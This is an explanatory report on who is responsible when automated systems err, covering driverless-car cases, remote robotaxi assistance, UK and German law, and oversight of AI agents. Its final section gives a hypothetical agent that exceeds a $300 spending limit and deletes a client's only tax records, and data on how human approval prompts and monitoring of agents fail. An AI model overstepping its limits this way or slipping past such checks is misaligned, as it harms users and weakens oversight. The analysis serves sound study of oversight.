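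Arizona law may explain why Uber was not charged. To convict a company of a serious crime, prosecutors generally have to show that its directors or senior managers took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A manager's failure to watch camera footage might not meet that test. Polk also made the decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

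She returned the case against Vasquez to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

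Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the two accounts. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

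Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. She had enough time to prevent the crash, and Uber's rules banned using a phone at the wheel. But she was the only one to face criminal charges, although the NTSB attributed the crash partly to Uber's decisions. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Meyer, 2019).

### Benavides v. Tesla

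On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla.

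Their case included claims of defective design and inadequate warnings. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, they argued that the car lacked three technologies:

- a location limit that would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
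- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also objected to the name "Autopilot", which they said encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee's testimony gave them some support. "I trusted the technology too much," he said, according to Condon (2025), *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*. He had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, states that the car had detected both the stop sign and the parked Tahoe.

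Tesla blamed McGee alone. Before the trial, it told Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". Its lawyer pointed out that Tesla tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which Tesla said overrode the car's safety features. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

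### How 33 per cent became $243 million

The jury put the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at about $129 million. Tesla owes only its share of that amount, plus the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone.

Tesla's share of compensatory damages: $129 million × 0.33 = about $42.6 million

Total: $42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's share as $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's 67 per cent comes to about $86 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla does not have to pay any of that amount that McGee's settlement left unpaid.

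More than four-fifths of the award is therefore punitive. If the jury had found Tesla only 10 per cent responsible and awarded the same punitive damages, Tesla would still have owed about $213 million. A company estimating what supervised automation might cost it has to consider how a jury would view its marketing and its conduct after a crash, as well as how much the jury would blame the driver. In this case, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing crash data that they later recovered. Tesla called it a mistake, but the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations in October 2025, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

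It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had been injured instead and had lost $10 million, then with the same division of fault he would recover $3.3 million in a state that only reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault. In most states he would get nothing, because they bar claims by people who were mostly to blame.

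### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

The Chamber argues in its brief that the three missing technologies were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for no reason and cause a collision behind it. It also argues that no car at the time would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers that looking away is dangerous.

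The argument about industry custom is weaker for two of the technologies. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. That year, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla had a working example and an official recommendation before the Key Largo crash.

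Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee would have been driving manually, and people drop their phones in ordinary cars too. The plaintiffs' case depends on McGee having acted differently because he trusted the system. His testimony supports that, but he also had a reason to shift some of the blame to Tesla.

The punitive damages may be easier for Tesla to reduce. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel them or limit them to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit would be about $128 million and the total would fall to about $170 million. If it means the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, which is too high to reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla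 has also pointed to a pre-trial agreement that it says sets the same three-to-one limit.

In another Florida case, a state appeals court ruled in 2025 that the estate of Jeremy Banner could not seek punitive damages. Banner died when his Tesla hit a lorry while Autopilot was on. The Chamber cites the decision to argue that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards.

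### Other drivers, other outcomes

Tesla has won when the driver was easier to blame or the evidence against the system was weaker. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, held in California in 2023. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found for Tesla. Another Californian jury that year rejected a driver's claim against the company that Autopilot had steered her into a kerb.

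Many other cases never reached a jury. In 2024, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Model X hit a motorway barrier with Autopilot on. Tesla turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, about a quarter of what the jury awarded. The 67–33 split is a poor guide to what the next jury will do, because there have been so few verdicts and Tesla chooses which cases to settle.

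Sometimes a driver overrides the automated system and is no longer merely supervising it. In July 2026, the NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla Model 3 had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Criminal courts have usually treated Level 2 drivers like any other drivers. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. Newsday describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using partial automation. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation.

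China's highest court took the same position in February 2026, when it published a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow. A drunk man had used a device to defeat his car's attention checks and fallen asleep in the passenger seat while driver assistance was on. The courts convicted him of dangerous driving because a person who turns on driver assistance remains the driver. The case was easy because he had tricked the monitor, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat someone whose attention merely drifted.

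### Britain's immunity for the "user-in-charge"

In most of these disputes, a court had to decide after a crash what the driver should have been doing. Britain has tried to settle that in advance for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the self-driving feature may operate. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives.

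When an authorised feature is on, a person in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so is the "user-in-charge". That person commits no offence through the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company. The user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive, because the immunity does not cover offences such as being drunk, nor does it cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally.

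The immunity can continue after the person takes control. Suppose the car enters a junction too fast and the person takes over half a second before a collision. They are still immune if the offence results from what the car did earlier and they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have in the circumstances.

The car ends the immunity by issuing a "transition demand", an instruction to the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. If the period is ten seconds, the person is still immune after eight seconds but generally not after 12. They cannot avoid this by moving to the back seat, because under the Act they remain the user-in-charge until someone else takes over or the feature is switched off.

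Someone who misses the deadline loses the immunity, but the Act does not treat the car's movements as theirs, so a prosecutor must still prove an offence such as careless driving. The car must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. If it does not meet that requirement and an offence results, the person keeps the immunity.

The burden of proof depends on what the user-in-charge claims. A user-in-charge who claims the ordinary immunity has to prove that no transition period had run out. One who missed the deadline but blames the car's response needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases, the driver will depend heavily on the car's records, which the company may hold.

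Drivers cannot rely on any of this until the government brings these sections into force. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Until then, anyone using driver assistance in Britain is responsible for the car's driving.

The immunity covers only criminal offences. A separate 2018 law requires the insurer to compensate people injured by an insured automated car that was driving itself, so victims do not have to wait for a decision on whether the driver or the software was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. However, the insurer does not have to compensate the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person negligently letting the car drive itself when it should not have.

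### Germany's duty to stay ready

Since 2017, Germany has allowed drivers of suitably automated cars to look away from the road. Under its Road Traffic Act, the person who turns the system on still counts as the driver and must stay alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay when the car signals them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer be used as intended. The government's explanation of the law gave other motorists honking at the car as an example of such circumstances.

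A German driver can therefore be at fault even if the car never requests a handover. This rule gives some protection against silent failures, but it makes drivers less certain how far they can relax. Someone absorbed in a film may not hear the honking, and a court would have to decide whether they should have heard it.

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets out what the car must do if the driver does not respond to a handover request. Unless there is an urgent problem, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts a controlled stop. It then slows down with its hazard lights on. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to plan for a supervisor who fails to respond, which Uber had not done adequately in Tempe.

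Under German law, a driver can still be held responsible for a crash after the car has stopped safely. If a lorry runs into the stationary car, the car's driver may have to compensate anyone injured unless the driver can show that he or she was not at fault, and prosecutors can charge the driver with negligently causing injury or death. The car's registered keeper is generally liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to a limit that the 2017 law doubled to €10 million for automated driving. The car must record when control passed between the driver and the system and when the system prompted the driver to take over, so a court can establish how much notice the driver had.

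Britain and Germany could reach different results when a car fails without issuing a transition demand. Suppose an authorised car on a motorway begins drifting between lanes, other motorists honk for 20 seconds, and the car then hits a motorcyclist. A British user-in-charge would keep the immunity because there was no demand, but a German driver could be prosecuted for not taking over when the honking began.

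## Who answers when one remote worker supports many vehicles?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. When it meets a situation it cannot resolve, it contacts a remote worker, who may be thousands of miles away and may have been helping a different car a minute earlier. That worker influences the car for only a few seconds of the journey, so it is hard to say how much responsibility they should bear for what the car does.

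### How remote assistance works

Suppose a parked lorry blocks a driverless taxi's lane, and the only way past is over the centre line. The car stops and sends a request with camera images. Software passes the request to an available worker, called a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and either answers a question or suggests a path around the lorry. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.

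Aurora runs driverless trucks, and Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens remote assistance to the advice a dispatcher gives a human truck driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, objects to a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not continuously watch any car and respond only when a car sends a request.

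Remote assistance is a triggered check, made only when the car asks for it, so an error that the car makes with confidence may never reach an assistant. When a car waits for an answer, the assistant is briefly in the loop. But Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. So the same worker can be essential to some decisions and have no effect on others.

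Assistants also respond to crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, so a poor connection impairs the driving itself. With remote assistance, a delay makes the advice late, but the car is still driving and should be able to stop safely by itself. The two jobs also carry different responsibility, because a remote driver chooses the car's movements much as an ordinary driver does, while an assistant supplies one piece of information that the car may or may not use.

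### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The assistants wait in a shared pool for requests rather than each watching 43 cars at once, so the ratio is a poor measure of how busy they are. Their workload depends on how often the cars ask for help, how long each answer takes and how many requests arrive together.

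Waymo's cars were giving about 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each of the 70 assistants on duty. If every ride produced one request that took 30 seconds to answer, an assistant would be busy for 17 minutes an hour. With three requests per ride, that would rise to 51 minutes, and cars would often have to wait. Waymo has not published the number of requests per ride, so at 43 cars per assistant, the assistants could be either lightly loaded or overloaded. The 70 also include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, and assistants are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for.

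An average also doesn't show when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that the outage stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo vehicles. Waymo later explained that its cars sometimes ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights, and that a surge of these requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses. If 1,600 cars each sent a request that took 30 seconds to answer at the same moment, and all 70 assistants were free and qualified to respond, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes for its answer.

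A legal limit on the number of cars per assistant would not prevent this, because a company could comply and its assistants could still be overwhelmed if a bad software update made its cars request help twice as often. Waiting time at the busiest moments and the share of wrong answers would be better measures. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service when the assistants are overloaded. Removing vehicles reduces the workload directly, and only the company can do it.

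### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, that shows how much can depend on one answer.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

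The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

The remote assistant gave a wrong answer to a simple question. Whether the assistant was careless depends on what the screen showed and how long they had to look at it, and the NTSB's account covers neither. Waymo judges its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could encourage haste.

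The prompt's wording may have contributed. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. A still image could also have caught the lights between flashes. The NTSB has not said whether the assistant saw stills or video, or whether the assistant could reply "I can't tell".

The car was right to stop and request help, but it then accepted a wrong answer. Waymo stresses that its cars can reject unsafe suggestions, and its letter describes one that waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route. In that case, the car's own sensors could show that the advice was unsafe to follow yet. In Austin, the car requested help with a question it had not resolved itself, so it may have had little to check the answer against. Driving past the bus could be illegal even if the road ahead was clear enough for the car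 to avoid a collision.

Waymo designed the prompt and allowed one reply to release the car, so a wrong answer led to a violation. It could have asked a second assistant to confirm the answer. If each were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. Two people looking at the same poor image would probably make the same mistake more often than that, so a stricter rule might work better, such as keeping the car stopped until its own sensors show that the arms have folded. This would usually cause only a short delay. Waymo also knew about the danger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had opened an inquiry into how its cars behaved around school buses in October 2025, and Waymo had filed a recall in December.

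Markey's office later asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. The one-way delay from Waymo's American centres is typically about 150 milliseconds, and the bus had been standing there long enough for four cars to pass it.

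### What investigators have found since

The January incident was one of many illegal passings in Austin. The school district had documented 23 by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB later added another from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. It has not announced a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

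NHTSA's findings concern more than the remote staff. Waymo's recall addressed a software fault that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping, and the company said it finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's stated completion date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

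That would be an improvement, though some violations may go uncited. If the later incidents share a software fault, retraining assistants would fix little. If many involved different assistants giving the same wrong answer, the cause is probably the task they were given.

### Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff intervened, where they worked, what qualifications they held, how long signals took to reach them, whether they could drive the vehicles, and how the companies dealt with fatigue and mistakes. All seven replied. The table combines their letters with figures from later correspondence, which his office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

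| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | Where staff work | One-way signal delay (milliseconds) | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 to staff, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given | 7½ hours of active work |
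| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 | Not given |

Waymo has a recovery tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move slowly off a fast road at fixed steering angles. The company said it had never used the tool outside training.

The report is most critical of Waymo's overseas staff, who make up about half its assistants. They need a Philippine driving licence and training in local American road rules, but not an American licence. Markey's office argues that this lets people who have never passed an American driving test influence cars on American roads, and adds that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer than from the United States. The licence seems the stronger concern, because the extra tenth of a second is small beside the seconds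 an assistant takes to read a request and reply, and Waymo's assistants do not handle last-moment collision avoidance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no equivalent threshold exists for remote assistance.

The overseas arrangement could also affect who pays. Waymo oversees these workers through outside vendors, and its own staff also supervise them directly. A company is not usually vicariously liable for contractors, so someone injured after a worker gave a wrong answer might have to show that Waymo itself was careless or that it controlled the work closely enough to count as the employer.

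The companies also respond to mistakes differently. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification and requires retraining. May Mobility turns the incident into a training simulation, counsels the worker and may dismiss workers whose mistakes are persistent or severe. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its software or procedures. All of these responses can be reasonable, but only Aurora, in its answer on user error, raises the possibility that the tools were at fault. If a confusing screen contributed to a mistake, a company that mainly corrects the worker may leave that screen unchanged for the next one.

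### What the companies withheld

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles send requests for help. May Mobility argued that the figures were not comparable between companies and could be misleading. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative about its system, because the cars resolve most of them without help.

Waymo's point about raw requests is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would leave out the requests that made no difference. Waymo withheld it too, along with its staff-to-vehicle ratios and internal policies.

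Motional gave a trend instead of a rate. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions were about passing unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 per cent. This suggests that the cars have become better at passing obstacles, but it does not show that they need less help overall. If total requests had grown from 100 to 2,000, for example, requests about obstacles would have risen from 90 to 120.

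Every company's main defence was that the automated system does the driving and will not follow dangerous advice. Markey's office cites the Austin school bus incident as evidence against this. The incident shows that a car can follow wrong advice, but one case cannot show how often the safeguard fails, and the companies have not published figures that would show how common such failures are.

Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation. His office says no federal standards govern remote assistance.

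### Crashes with a remote driver in control

Tesla had crashes to report. In May, two months after its letter, it stopped redacting the descriptions in the crash reports that it files with NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes with a remote worker at the controls:

- In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward. A remote driver took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
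- In January 2026, a remote driver hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a robotaxi in Houston had stopped on a dead-end road. A remote worker guiding it out went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The earlier two happened in Austin with a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

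Tesla had told Markey that remote driving was a last resort. A worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. All three crashes happened within the 10 mph limit. The limit probably kept the damage small, but it did not improve the remote driver's view of a kerb or a tree stump.

The count had risen to five by November, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blogger's analysis of the federal filings (Motorhead, 2026). Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. This is expected, since neither company uses remote driving. It does not show that remote assistance is safer overall, because a crash that followed bad advice would not be recorded as having a remote driver at the controls.

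The five crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over. They could have come from 50 remote drives or 50,000. Remote drivers also get the hardest cases, because they take over only after the car has failed to get out of a situation on its own.

A driver and a manufacturer can dispute responsibility only if the record shows which of them was in control, and the reports can leave this unclear. Motorhead found that Tesla had recorded its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, but had not marked a remote operator in the driver field for two of them. In those two, only the written descriptions showed that a person had been driving. While Tesla was redacting those descriptions, an outsider could have blamed the software for a worker's mistake, or failed to notice that a worker had needed to take over from the software.

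### Germany names a person and insures them

Germany has gone furthest in defining the remote worker's role. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows vehicles to drive with no one on board in approved areas if a person called the "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes.

The supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle signals, and they do not have to watch constantly. They must then assess the proposed manoeuvre and approve it only if they have enough information and it would not endanger traffic. They must switch the system off when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a safe state. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse one that would put people in danger.

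The law also requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, to maintain the vehicle and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. As with other cars in Germany, the keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault. A claim against the supervisor does require proof of fault, which treats supervisors more leniently than drivers. The keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too.

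This division of liability seems fair. A supervisor who approves a manoeuvre without looking has breached their own duty, but an injured person can claim from the keeper without proving that breach. The insurance also protects the supervisor from paying for a momentary mistake. However, the law does not fix the number of vehicles per supervisor, so a keeper could still give a supervisor too many requests to assess properly.

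Germany has separate rules for remote driving. Under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025, a person who steers a vehicle from a control centre counts as its driver.

### Britain licenses the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives immunity to a "user-in-charge" for how the car drives. For journeys where nobody in the car has that role, the Act provides for a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The government can require the operator to be of good repute, financially sound and competent. Using such a vehicle without a driver or a licensed operator's oversight will be an offence.

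A second company, which obtained the vehicle's authorisation, is responsible for how the automated system drives. If a car stopped correctly for an obstruction and the operator then left it blocking an ambulance for 20 minutes, the operator would be the obvious party to investigate. If the car drove into the ambulance, the obvious party would be the company that obtained the authorisation. Responsibility for the Austin incident would be harder to assign, because the remote worker's answer and the car's acceptance of it both contributed.

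Under the Act, the operator answers to the regulator for its staff, which suits a job that passes among a pool of workers. Unlike German law, the Act does not list duties for the individual assistant. The licensing scheme, like the immunity, is not yet in force, and its detailed rules depend on regulations.

### Texas and California

Under a 2017 Texas statute, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator while the system is on, even if the owner is not in the vehicle. This makes Waymo, rather than the assistant in Michigan, answerable for passing the school bus in Austin. But the rule applies only to traffic law. If the car had hit a child, the family would have had to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability, and could in principle also have sued the assistant.

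A second Texas law, passed in 2025, has required companies since May 2026 to have the state's authorisation to run commercial driverless vehicles. The state can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public, so it can respond to a pattern of incidents that individual traffic tickets would not stop.

California regulates both the company and its staff, though mostly through the company's permit. Zoox's letter cites a California rule on training remote staff, and Nuro's says that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. For years, police had difficulty ticketing driverless cars because there was no driver to receive the ticket. Since July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the department. The department can use the notice, which is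 not a fine, when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

Neither state makes a remote assistant the legal driver merely for giving advice. This protects the assistant from a traffic conviction but gives them less protection in a civil claim. Neither state has an equivalent of Germany's rule that the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor.

### Drones and ships

Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for most small commercial drones, a remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight. That pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and nobody may pilot more than one drone at a time. The agency can waive both limits.

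Personal responsibility makes sense for someone flying one drone they can see, but less sense for a worker who occasionally steps in while software flies dozens of drones to customers' houses. In August 2025, the agency proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flights beyond visual range that would move most of the responsibility to the company. The company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee safety, and flight coordinators would monitor the flights without needing a pilot's certificate. The company's role would resemble that of Britain's licensed operator, but the proposal adds a named person inside the company.

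In shipping, an individual remains in charge. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been preparing a code for ships that sail with few or no people aboard. It planned a voluntary code for 2026 and a binding one that would take effect in 2032, so for now shipowners remain bound by conventions written for ships with crews. Countries working on the code agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The shipping company would keep its own safety management duties, so both the master and the company would be responsible.

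A ship's master can reasonably bear that responsibility if the job comes with the authority to delay a voyage or refuse unsafe orders. The assistant in Novi could answer a question about a bus, but had no say in how Waymo worded the question or what the car did with the answer. Treating the assistant as a master would create a new legal duty without giving them more control over the car.

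## Who answers for what an AI agent does between checks?

Robotaxi assistants work for the company that runs the car, but the person supervising an AI agent is often the customer, who gives it a task and checks on it now and then while doing other things.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account. The user states a goal and the model picks an action. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next one. This continues until the model finishes or pauses with a question for the user, or until the user stops it. One request can lead to hundreds of actions.

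At a hypothetical accountancy firm, the office manager tells an agent at 10.00 to buy a replacement scanner for no more than $300, then clear duplicate files out of the client folders. She goes into a meeting and doesn't look at the screen again until 11.00. At 10.20 the agent orders a $2,900 scanner. At 10.40 it deletes the only copy of a client's tax records because it wrongly matched them to another file.

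### Where a person can step in

The manager could have required the agent to ask before every action, which would have put her in the loop. She would have seen both the order and the deletion, but they would have been mixed in with perhaps 150 requests to load a web page or open a folder. The agent would also have had to wait while she was in her meeting.

Approving a plan instead would not have helped her catch either error, because both arose later. Many agents can list their intended steps before they start, and reading the list takes a minute. Here the list would have been "order a scanner, then delete duplicates", which is what she wanted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

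Interrupting the agent would put her on the loop, but that works only if she is watching at 10.20.

If she reviews the work afterwards, she may be able to send the scanner back, but she can restore the records only if the firm has a backup. Faas and colleagues studied university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. They expect delayed review to become more common because it can cover more work as agents do more.

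She could also have set limits beforehand. A $300 cap on the payment card and a folder the agent could read but not delete from would have prevented both errors, even with nobody watching.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and on Claude Code sessions, which researchers could follow from start to finish.

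People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

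Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, though not every interruption catches an error. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, and in 17 per cent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 per cent holds for experienced users, they step in to supply context or a correction in about three turns out of 100. The study does not show how many harmful actions they let through.

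People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks that customers gave their agents, but in only 67 per cent of actions on complex ones. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73 per cent of all sampled actions. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported a human where there was none.

Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate a task of 150 actions would include about one.

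The data cover one company's models over a few months, and nearly half the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result by running it. An accountant, by contrast, may not find out that a file is missing until the client asks for it.

### What an approval is worth

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic justified the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by reporting that users had approved 97 per cent of the prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions had started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

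A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless. In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with one asking to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

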